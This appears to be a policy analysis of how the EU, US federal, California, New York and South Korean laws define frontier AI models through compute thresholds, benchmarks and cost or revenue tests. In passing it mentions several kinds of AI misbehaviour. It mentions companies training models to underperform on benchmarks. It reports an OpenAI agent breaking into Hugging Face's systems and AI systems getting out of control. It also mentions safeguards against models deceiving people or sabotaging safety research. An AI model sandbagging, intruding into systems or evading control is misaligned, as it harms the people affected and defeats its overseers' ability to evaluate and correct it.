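A company that wants to stay out of the category also has a reason to score badly on the benchmarks. It could train its model to fail them, or test it in a way that hides its ability. The paper would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, prescribe exactly how to run each test, and let the regulator's result prevail if it is substantially better than the company's. It also expects companies to avoid low scores to protect their reputation. That is plausible for a company selling a general-purpose model, but less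 so for one that can advertise results on other benchmarks.

The benchmarks become less useful over time. The study counts one as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score, and lets the regulator lower that ceiling if some of the questions are faulty. By the middle of 2025, the authors thought that HumanEval was plausibly saturated and MMLU-Pro possibly close to it. The best results in their table were 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH level 5. On GPQA-diamond, which they described as clearly unsaturated in February 2025, leading models passed 90% before the end of that year. These four tests no longer usefully separate the leading models, even where the scores fall short of the one-point rule. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark of that name had lost its value,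 because models had seen some of the tasks in training and many of the tests rejected correct solutions. A regulator starting now would therefore need to replace at least five of the six benchmarks.

Saturation also weakens the formula. A model with perfect results on all four tests would score 4.90, and so would a much more capable successor. The authors recommend revising the benchmarks, threshold and testing instructions every six months. Older models would then leave the category as the threshold rose, as the Act's definition implies they should. But if the Commission added such a test and left the 10^25 presumption in place, an old model would still be presumed to qualify.

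### Counting the compute

For now, classification depends on a provider's estimate of its own compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run and any later training, so a model can cross the threshold after its release. If a company used 9×10^24 FLOP at first and then uses another 2×10^24 to improve the model's reasoning, the total of 1.1×10^25 exceeds the threshold and the company must notify the Commission.

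Companies often train models on synthetic data, text that another AI model has written. The compute used to generate this data counts unless the data is publicly accessible, and that includes compute for data the company discards. If a model writes 100 solutions to a problem and the company trains on the best ten, the company must count the compute used to produce all 100. Compute for safety tests does not count, nor does compute for failed experiments that only taught the engineers something.

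The rule on distillation leaves a larger gap. In distillation, a company trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger "parent", and the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the parent. Suppose the parent took 2×10^26 FLOP to train. Generating private training material with it takes 3×10^24 FLOP, and training the smaller model on that material takes another 4×10^24. The smaller model's total is 7×10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, although it may have learned much of what the parent can do. The exclusion is understandable, since including the parent's compute would put even tiny distilled models in the category. But it makes compute least informative about capability for distilled models, which companies like to sell cheaply to large numbers of people.

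Estimates may be off by up to 30%. A company could therefore report 8×10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04×10^25. The guidelines also count every operation equally, regardless of how long the numbers are. This avoids the problem with the American supercomputer formula, which counted only arithmetic on long numbers. However, it also means that a quick, rough multiplication counts as much as a precise one.

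### When someone else modifies the model

The guidelines treat everything a company does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's life. An update doesn't create a new model, and the duty to assess risks continues throughout. This settles whether an updated model on a list of known models would count as a new one, but it also means that a model might change a great deal while keeping the same classification.

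A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2×10^25 FLOP. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the new one is presumed to be too, and the company that modified it takes on the full set of duties.

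If the second company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the general threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. In the example, a company that lacks the information would become a provider at one-sixth of the compute that an informed company could use, which gives it a reason to ask for the original figure.

The Commission justifies the one-third rule on the grounds that training on a fixed quantity of new data takes more compute in a large model than in a small one, so a single threshold for all models would be too lenient on small ones. But compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the original compute, so someone who does this would not become a provider under the rule. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the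 threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

### The position in late 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the updated text of Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) had reported that experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update the figure, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. There was no sign of a delegated act by early December.

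How the Commission has applied the procedures for individual models is less clear. Since August 2025 it has been able to designate models and to accept or reject providers' arguments, but there is no confirmed public case of either. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but it is unclear whether it has published one. Without a list, outsiders cannot tell how many models the category contains.

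The scientific panel could also force a decision by issuing an alert. *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), part of the EU's rules for the panel, gives the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, two weeks to process a complete alert. The Office then either closes the alert or takes steps such as demanding information or testing the model.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (whichever is higher, according to the guidelines). The staff is small for the job. The chairs of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, but in late July *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number in the evaluation unit at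 36. If the category grew to hundreds of models, a team of that size would have little time for each.

The Commission first used its new powers that month, when it demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. The requests came a few weeks after a series of security incidents, including one in which an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches.

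The questions continued into November, with no fine reported. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

These inquiries have not yet tested the definition, because OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the most advanced models by any measure. A dispute over "match or exceed" is more likely to come from a company with a middling model that has just passed 10^25 FLOP, or from one that reports a figure slightly below that. The Commission may struggle to check a reported compute figure. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, the Future Society and other groups complained that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers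 declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and test results.

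## How 10^26 operations became the American threshold

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the European one, and it began as a stopgap. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions that determined which AI models companies had to report to the government. The 10^26 threshold was to apply only "until such technical conditions are defined". The department never finished defining them, and the threshold remained in use after the order was revoked.

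### The order's two tests

Section 3(k) of the order defines a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by the dangerous abilities it has or could easily be given. The Department of Energy AI Act later borrowed this wording. The model must also have at least tens of billions of parameters. The order's examples of dangerous abilities are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. As in the EU, safeguards do not exempt a model from the definition.

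A company would have struggled to apply this definition to a model it had not yet trained, but the order required reports on planned training. It also required details of security, who held the model's parameters, and red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, these requirements covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Counting integer operations presumably stopped developers from avoiding the rule by using whole-number arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23. Owners also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed could reach 10^26 in about twelve days.

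*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that compute alone determined whether a company had to report a general-purpose model. A harmless model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP was therefore subject to the duties and a dangerous one trained with 5×10^25 FLOP was not, although section 3(k) would have covered only the dangerous one.

### Why 10^26 meant unexplored territory

Three months before the order, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, suggested a blanket exemption for models trained with fewer than "(say) 1E26 FLOP", or 10^26 operations. The exemption was meant to reassure small companies and academics that the rules did not apply to them. A footnote estimated that a training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more. The paper gave the figure as an example of a level below which regulators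 need not worry, and did not suggest that models become dangerous at that point. It is not known whether the order's drafters took the number from the paper.

According to LawAI, the threshold was set at 10^26 because the most capable models of the time had used 5×10^25 FLOP or less, so a model trained with 10^26 would have been a large step into the unknown. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, similarly say that the order targets only models above the frontier, whereas the EU also targets those at the frontier. They argue that a regulator should choose 10^26 only if it believes that no existing model has worrying abilities, even after its developer has improved it with tools and further training. They also suggest that regulators could lower a threshold about tenfold as a buffer against future improvements of this kind.

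The gap between 5×10^25 and 10^26 is only a factor of two, or about six months at the usual growth in training compute, but it took longer to close. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still reported no known model above 10^26, so the threshold may not have applied to any publicly known model while the order was in force.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the number arbitrary. The exact figure is, since 8×10^25 would have been just as defensible, but there was a reason to put the line a little above the largest existing models, which was to mark where unexplored territory began. That reason no longer applies once several companies have trained models with 10^26 FLOP.

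The order therefore told the Commerce Department to update its conditions regularly, and Heim and Koessler thought someone should check the threshold at least every couple of months. They thought regulators might raise it as they learned that larger models were manageable, or lower it as better methods produced the same capability from less compute. But a lower threshold would also cover start-ups and universities. Two versions of a California bill resolved this dilemma in opposite ways.

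### California changes "or" to "and"

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Before training a "covered model", developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", which was also the reasoning behind the order. The bill also used the order's figure of 10^20 operations a second for computing clusters.

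The text of May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model if its training compute was large enough that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" than a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The June amendments, marked up in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), deleted this performance test and added a condition that the compute must cost more than $100 million. The bill that the California Legislature passed at the end of August kept the cost condition. As formulas, the two definitions are:

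May text: C > 10^26 or S ≥ S₂₀₂₄

Final text: C > 10^26 and p × C > $100 million

Here C is the training compute, S the model's expected performance, S₂₀₂₄ the performance of a 10^26-operation model in 2024, and p the market price of one operation.

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics had worried the performance test would cover smaller and smaller models over time. Wiener announced the cost condition at a public meeting and explained, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, "We're not looking to cover startups."

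At first the cost condition made little difference. On the H100 chips in the European Commission's example, running at half their top speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million hours of chip time, which costs $100 million at $1.78 an hour. The bill required developers to use the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips could not report a low internal cost. But it did not specify which chips, so the same amount of training could fall on either side of the $100 million line. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, cites rough estimates by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older chip.

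### Why one version widens and the other narrows

Suppose a company trains a model in 2024 with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, for $110 million. Both versions cover that model. A few years later, better methods let a second company match the model's performance with a tenth of the compute, and cheaper chips let a third company buy slightly more than 10^26 FLOP for $20 million.

| Model | Training compute | Cost | Performance | May text | Final text |
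|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2024 | Just over 10^26 | $110 million | The 2024 standard | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient, later | Just over 10^25 | $2 million | Same as the original | Covered | Not covered |
| Cheap, later | Just over 10^26 | $20 million | Well above the original | Covered | Not covered |

The May text covers the efficient model because of its performance and the cheap model because of its compute. The final text excludes both, although the cheap model may be far more capable than the original. At the cheap model's price for compute, a developer would need about 5×10^26 FLOP to spend $100 million, so the effective threshold has risen fivefold without any change to the law.

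The gap between the versions grows every year. Assume that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year, the price of compute halves every two years, and 10^26 FLOP cost exactly $100 million in 2024.

| Year | May text: smallest run that meets the 2024 standard | Final text: smallest run that costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 2026 | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | 2×10^26 FLOP |
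| 2028 | 1.2×10^24 FLOP | 4×10^26 FLOP |

On these assumptions, the final version would not cover a model trained in 2028 with 3×10^26 FLOP. Training an equally capable model with 2024 methods would have taken about 2.4×10^28 FLOP. The final version also adjusted the $100 million for consumer inflation from 2026, which would have raised the threshold a little further while computing got cheaper.

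From 2027 a state agency was to revise the compute threshold every year, but it had no power over the cost condition. The Assembly committee presented this limit as reassurance, since only the legislature could extend coverage to cheaper models. It also meant the agency could not have fixed the problem in the example. Even if it had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the efficient model would still have cost $98 million less than the condition required.

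Mowshowitz objected that the bill, written to get stronger over time, would now get weaker. He conceded that the practical effect might be small, because the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. One reader replied that the bill was only "mildly weakened", because it still covered the companies most likely to discover dangerous abilities first.

That defence holds only as long as the danger is confined to frontier models. Heim and Koessler observe that cheaper computing lets more developers afford to train a model with a given amount of compute, but doesn't make that model any safer. A regulator who raises the threshold because computing has become cheaper reduces the burden on those developers but accepts more risk. The $100 million condition is therefore best understood as a test of whether a developer can afford to comply, much like a revenue threshold.

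### Freezing the comparison at 2024

The words "in 2024" turned a comparison between models into an absolute test. A model that met the 2024 standard would still be covered in 2034, however far its rivals had advanced. The fixed date also avoids the doubt about what "current" and "today's" meant in the 2023 definitions.

Like any fixed standard, the 2024 one would eventually cover most serious general-purpose models. The May text addressed this with a relative test, the "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim it before training if its model would be no more capable than one that was already exempt, or than an uncovered model that plainly lacked hazardous abilities, and would score lower on all relevant benchmarks. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in *Thoughts on SB 1047* that perhaps three organisations would have to argue from scratch that their models were safe,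 while the others could point to a stronger model that was already exempt. The legislature later removed the exemption as well.

To enforce the May text, a regulator would first have needed to know how well a model trained with 10^26 operations performed in 2024, and no such model was publicly known that year. The regulator could have extrapolated from models trained with half as many operations. But *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that although larger training runs reliably improve a model's next-word predictions, that improvement is a poor guide to how well the model performs particular tasks.

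The regulator would also have had to decide which 10^26 model set the standard, because a company could waste that much compute on bad data and produce a model that a small one easily matched. Greenblatt, who supported the bill, wanted it to specify the best performance that developers could achieve with 2024 methods. Even that leaves some doubt, since methods improved during that year.

The regulator would then need test results that stay comparable for years. Companies retire old models, so it would have to keep some from 2024 usable and run new tests on them. Saturated benchmarks are less of a problem here than for the EU's comparison with the latest models, because the regulator only has to check whether a new model reaches an old score. Such benchmarks still don't work if the old score was already close to the maximum, or if newer models have seen the questions in training.

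Because the duties began before training, developers would have had to forecast performance too, probably from smaller trial runs that only they could see. An agency could have made this easier by publishing an equivalent compute figure each year, such as the 1.1×10^25 FLOP for 2026 in the table above. After *Loper Bright*, a federal law would need to grant an agency this power explicitly.

Greenblatt would have dropped the performance test and kept only the 10^26 FLOP threshold, because it was simpler and he didn't trust benchmarks. His version would cover the cheap model in the example but not the efficient one. This seems a reasonable compromise for a few years, but it relies on the legislature to notice when efficient models have become dangerous.

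### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that a key question was whether to base the threshold on cost and "number of computations" or on a system's actual risks. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, while it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

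Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he announced that he had enlisted leading experts. Their work became the California report of 2025.

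His point about smaller models is a good criticism of the final text. It is weaker against the May text, which would have covered a small general-purpose model if it performed well enough. The legislature had removed that test because critics feared it would cover small models. Neither version would have covered a specialised model for designing viruses, because even the May text measured general performance. The executive order's lower threshold for biological data was one way to cover such models, though Heim and Koessler were unsure that it made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so the lower threshold could cover a great many developers, and there was little evidence that compute predicts what these tools can do.

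In a statement quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, rejected regulating uses instead of models, arguing that if a company has developed a dangerous model unsafely, rules about what people may do with it are unenforceable. One of the bill's sponsors had made a similar point before the vote, saying that laws against terrorism do not stop terrorists. Both arguments are persuasive for weapons and cyberattacks, where one user can do enormous harm. They are less persuasive for the settings Newsom listed, such as automated decisions about people, where there is usually an identifiable organisation to hold legally responsible.

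### The number outlives the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. When the federal government next defined a frontier model, it left out compute. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency designate "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access before they release it to other trusted partners. This scheme is voluntary, but a secret threshold would be hard to defend in a law with fines, because companies could not check their own models against it.

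States continued to use the figure of 10^26. In September 2025, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which sets the threshold at the same number of operations but has no minimum training cost.

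## The laws in force in California, New York and South Korea

California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026 and South Korea's on 22 January. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three use the figure of 10^26 FLOP but combine it with different conditions, so they do not cover the same models or companies.

### California's three definitions

Governor Newsom approved the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The Act would not cover a model trained only on virus genomes, however much compute its developer used, because such a model is not a foundation model.

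A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A company's duties depend on which of these definitions it meets.

| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
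| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report catastrophic risks without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
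| Pay a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

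As the last row of the table shows, smaller frontier developers have to report incidents, but the section on civil penalties applies only to large ones, so revenue determines whether the Attorney General can seek a fine under the Act. Revenue is a rough measure of a company's resources, because it counts sales from any business and ignores money from investors. A start-up that has raised $3 billion and sold nothing is not a large frontier developer, even if it trains a model with 5×10^26 FLOP. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

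A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run in which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The unfinished model is not yet a frontier model, because the definition covers only a model that "was trained" with more than that amount. The company might therefore not have to report an accident halfway through training. But the whistleblower provisions refer to foundation models in general, so they protect a safety engineer who warns about the unfinished model or one of the company's smaller models.

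### Which training counts in California

The count towards 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards its successes.) If a developer trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and then uses 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2×10^26 and the result is a frontier model.

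The Act is less clear about companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a large retailer takes this laboratory's model, whose parameters are public, and uses 10^22 FLOP to adapt it for customer service. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the Act seems to count the laboratory's compute too, which would make the adapted model a frontier model. Curl's example is Airbnb, a home-rental company that makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a big enough Qwen model, it might technically qualify as a frontier developer.

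The definition of a frontier developer probably rules this out. It requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the retailer in the example has used only a ten-thousandth of that. A lawyer could reply that the counting rule includes earlier training, whoever did it. But the laboratory paid for that computing power years before, so it would be strange to say that the retailer used it.

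Under this narrower reading, a software company could build a very capable product on an open model and have no duties under the Act, which also worries Curl. Curl suggests counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI business, such as Google and Microsoft. The state would then have to define a substantial AI business and know how much compute went into the original model, which Alibaba has not disclosed for Qwen.

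Distillation creates a similar gap because the Act does not mention it. If a small model is trained to imitate a frontier model, only the compute used to train the small model seems to count. Curl thinks the state may need to add the larger model's compute. The Act also does not specify whether to count compute used to generate synthetic training data, though the European Commission's guidelines generally count it.

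### Why California fixed a number for a moving frontier

The Act's findings warn of serious risks from the "very most advanced" AI systems and call for legislation to "track the frontier" of AI research without burdening smaller companies behind it. The Act is therefore meant to cover whichever systems are most advanced at the time, but its test is a number that stays the same until the legislature changes it.

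*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares possible thresholds by how early a developer can apply them, how easily the quantity can be measured and whether outsiders can verify it. A relative threshold, which would cover only models that match the best available, does badly on all three. If a company decides in March to train a model with 2×10^26 FLOP and release it in December, its lawyers know in March that SB 53 will apply. Under a relative threshold, they would have to guess what competitors might release over the next nine months. The state would then have to compare models whose developers publish different tests, or none.

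No official document explains the choice in these terms, so this explanation is partly inference. The number was also familiar from Biden's executive order and SB 1047. But the Act tells officials who review the definitions to aim for simple ones that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify, which closely matches the working group's comparison.

The working group did not recommend relying on compute alone. It agreed with other researchers that a single threshold metric is "inadequate for governance", in a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. It pointed to the EU's alternative criteria and scientific panel, and wanted legislators to provide a way to change the metrics themselves as well as the threshold values. SB 53 kept a single metric for models and left any change of metric to a yearly review.

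### A state department reviews the definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update all three definitions. The goal is for "frontier model" to apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced companies. The definitions change only if the legislature passes another law. The Act gives the department no power to update the definition itself, although Curl describes it as able to do so.

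In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the bill, as then written, would let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, quotes a limit on that power. Even if the Attorney General found that developers far behind the frontier, or with fewer resources, might create a substantial catastrophic risk, only a new law could add them to the definition. By September, legislators had replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly advice from the department and dropped foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. The committee describes these changes as a response to the bill's opponents.

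The findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that California may then need more legislation. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that this could matter soon because, by its estimate, the efficiency of training methods has historically doubled about every 16 months. At that rate, a capability level that took 10^26 FLOP to reach in January 2026 would take only about 1.25×10^25 in January 2030, far below the threshold. The foundation also doubts that the department will be able to persuade the legislature to act each time.

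The department could recommend a test of capabilities instead of compute, an option the committee's analysis mentions. But the Act's preference for early determinations favors compute. The department is therefore supposed to keep the definitions accurate while preferring the kind of test most likely to become inaccurate. It could reconcile these aims by lowering the compute threshold as methods improve, but that would bring in more companies with no dangerous models.

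The department must also follow any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as this fits the Act's purposes. President Trump's 2026 order on "covered frontier models" is unlikely to supply a suitable definition, because its classified tests do not happen early and outsiders cannot check them.

The California Department of Technology invited comments on the three definitions until the end of May 2026 on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. In August, the State of California's register of agency reports listed no report as filed under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

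California may make a larger change. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies". If the legislature took that phrase literally, the standards would not depend on the definition of a frontier model. But the announcement also refers to oversight of "powerful AI models", a term that would still need a definition. These are recommendations, and SB 53's definitions remain in force.

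### The first dispute was about compliance

The first public dispute under SB 53 began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI had classified the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this classification required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. A large frontier developer violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own framework.

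OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In Nolan's account, nobody disputed that the Act covered the company or the model. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. The framework that the Act requires applies only to frontier models, so OpenAI might also have been able to argue that GPT-5.3-Codex fell below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above that threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Outsiders can estimate compute only when they have enough information, so GPT-5.3-Codex could still have been above it. But the short list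 shows how hard it would have been for the Midas Project to prove coverage if OpenAI had contested it.

No public dispute seems to have arisen in 2026 over whether SB 53 covers a particular company. The companies most likely to attract complaints are large and already publish safety frameworks. A dispute over coverage is more likely to involve a company that has never considered itself a frontier developer, such as one that modifies open models.

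### New York passed one definition and then replaced it

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

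Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*, an entry in a legal database, lists 19 March 2026 as the effective date of the first version. That version therefore seems to have been law for eight days, though there is no sign that anyone enforced it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, and other legal summaries give 1 January 2027 as the amended Act's effective date. So in early December 2026, New York's frontier developers have no duties under either version and should prepare for the amended one.

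The two versions use the same amount of compute but otherwise differ considerably.

| | First text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Any AI model | Foundation models |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training cost | More than $100 million | No condition |
| Distilled models | Covered if made from such a model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million | No separate rule |
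| Company with the full duties | Has trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models | Has trained a frontier model and has more than $500 million in annual revenue |

The first text measured cost much as SB 1047 had, and counted only the final training run. It also exempted accredited universities to the extent that they were doing academic research.

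National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes the main change as replacing compute cost with revenue. Four hypothetical cases show that this change helps some companies and burdens others.

| Case | First text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a model with 1.5×10^26 FLOP for $120 million | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| A company with $10 billion in revenue trains its first large model, with 1.5×10^26 FLOP, for $60 million | No duties | Full duties |
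| A start-up with no other models distils another company's frontier model for $8 million | No duties | No duties |
| A company with $10 billion in revenue that has already spent $400 million training frontier models distils one of them for $8 million | Full duties for the small model too | Full duties, but only for the models above 10^26 FLOP |

The law firm Davis Polk explains that the amended text has lighter duties because, like California's law, it distinguishes between frontier developers and large frontier developers. The original text had only one class of developer, so it would have placed the full duties on the start-up in the first case, which might spend most of its money on a single training run.

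The third case shows that the distillation clause was weaker than it looked. The small model would have been a frontier model under the first text because it cost more than $5 million to make. But the start-up would not have been a "large developer", because it had not spent $100 million in total. It could have distilled twelve such models at $8 million each before the duties applied to it.

CSIS thinks legislators probably added the clause because of DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025 and supposedly cost only $6 million to train. The clause would have covered R1 only if DeepSeek had distilled it from a model that met both the 10^26 and the $100 million conditions. Even then, DeepSeek would have had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million on such models.

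The definition of distillation was also narrow, covering only "supervised" techniques that produce a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities. A company could have argued that its model was noticeably less capable than the original, or that it had used the larger model only to grade the smaller one's answers during reinforcement learning. CSIS adds that other methods might produce small, powerful models without any distillation, and suspects that legislators removed the clause for this reason. Removing it made the Act simpler, but New York, like California, now has no rule for a cheap model that imitates an expensive one.

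New York's amended text also lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to the California committee's analysis. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which is normally 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

New York's Department of Financial Services will enforce the amended Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes its rulemaking power as broad. The department could probably use that power to clarify which training steps count toward the 10^26 threshold, but the number itself is in the statute, which an agency cannot normally override by regulation. If California's legislature changed its threshold in 2027, New York's would not change automatically, so the two states' definitions could soon diverge again.

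Michigan's House Bill 4668, which has not become law, would use thresholds in dollars instead of FLOPs. According to CSIS, the bill would cover models that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer had spent more than $100 million on compute for its models in the previous 12 months. This would include a relatively cheap model from a big laboratory, however the laboratory made it. But the $5 million threshold, like the cost condition in SB 1047, would weaken as computing gets cheaper.

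### South Korea requires three things at once

South Korea's AI Basic Act regulates AI in general, and only one of its provisions, Article 32, resembles the American laws. It covers AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. Koreans usually call these systems "high-performance AI". The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce a system's risks throughout its life, and be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must also report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act has a separate category, "high-impact AI", for sensitive uses such as medical devices and loan decisions. This category is unrelated to the EU's "high-impact capabilities".

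The enforcement decree sets the compute level at 10^26 FLOP and adds two conditions. The system must use the most advanced AI technology of the time, and it must pose a risk of serious and widespread effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A system is covered only if it meets all three conditions:

C ≥ 10^26 and T and R

Here C is the cumulative training compute, T means that the technology is among the most advanced, and R means that the risk is serious. The decree combines an absolute test, a relative test and a risk test. The EU also uses more than one kind of test, but there a model can enter the category through either its capabilities or a decision by the Commission.

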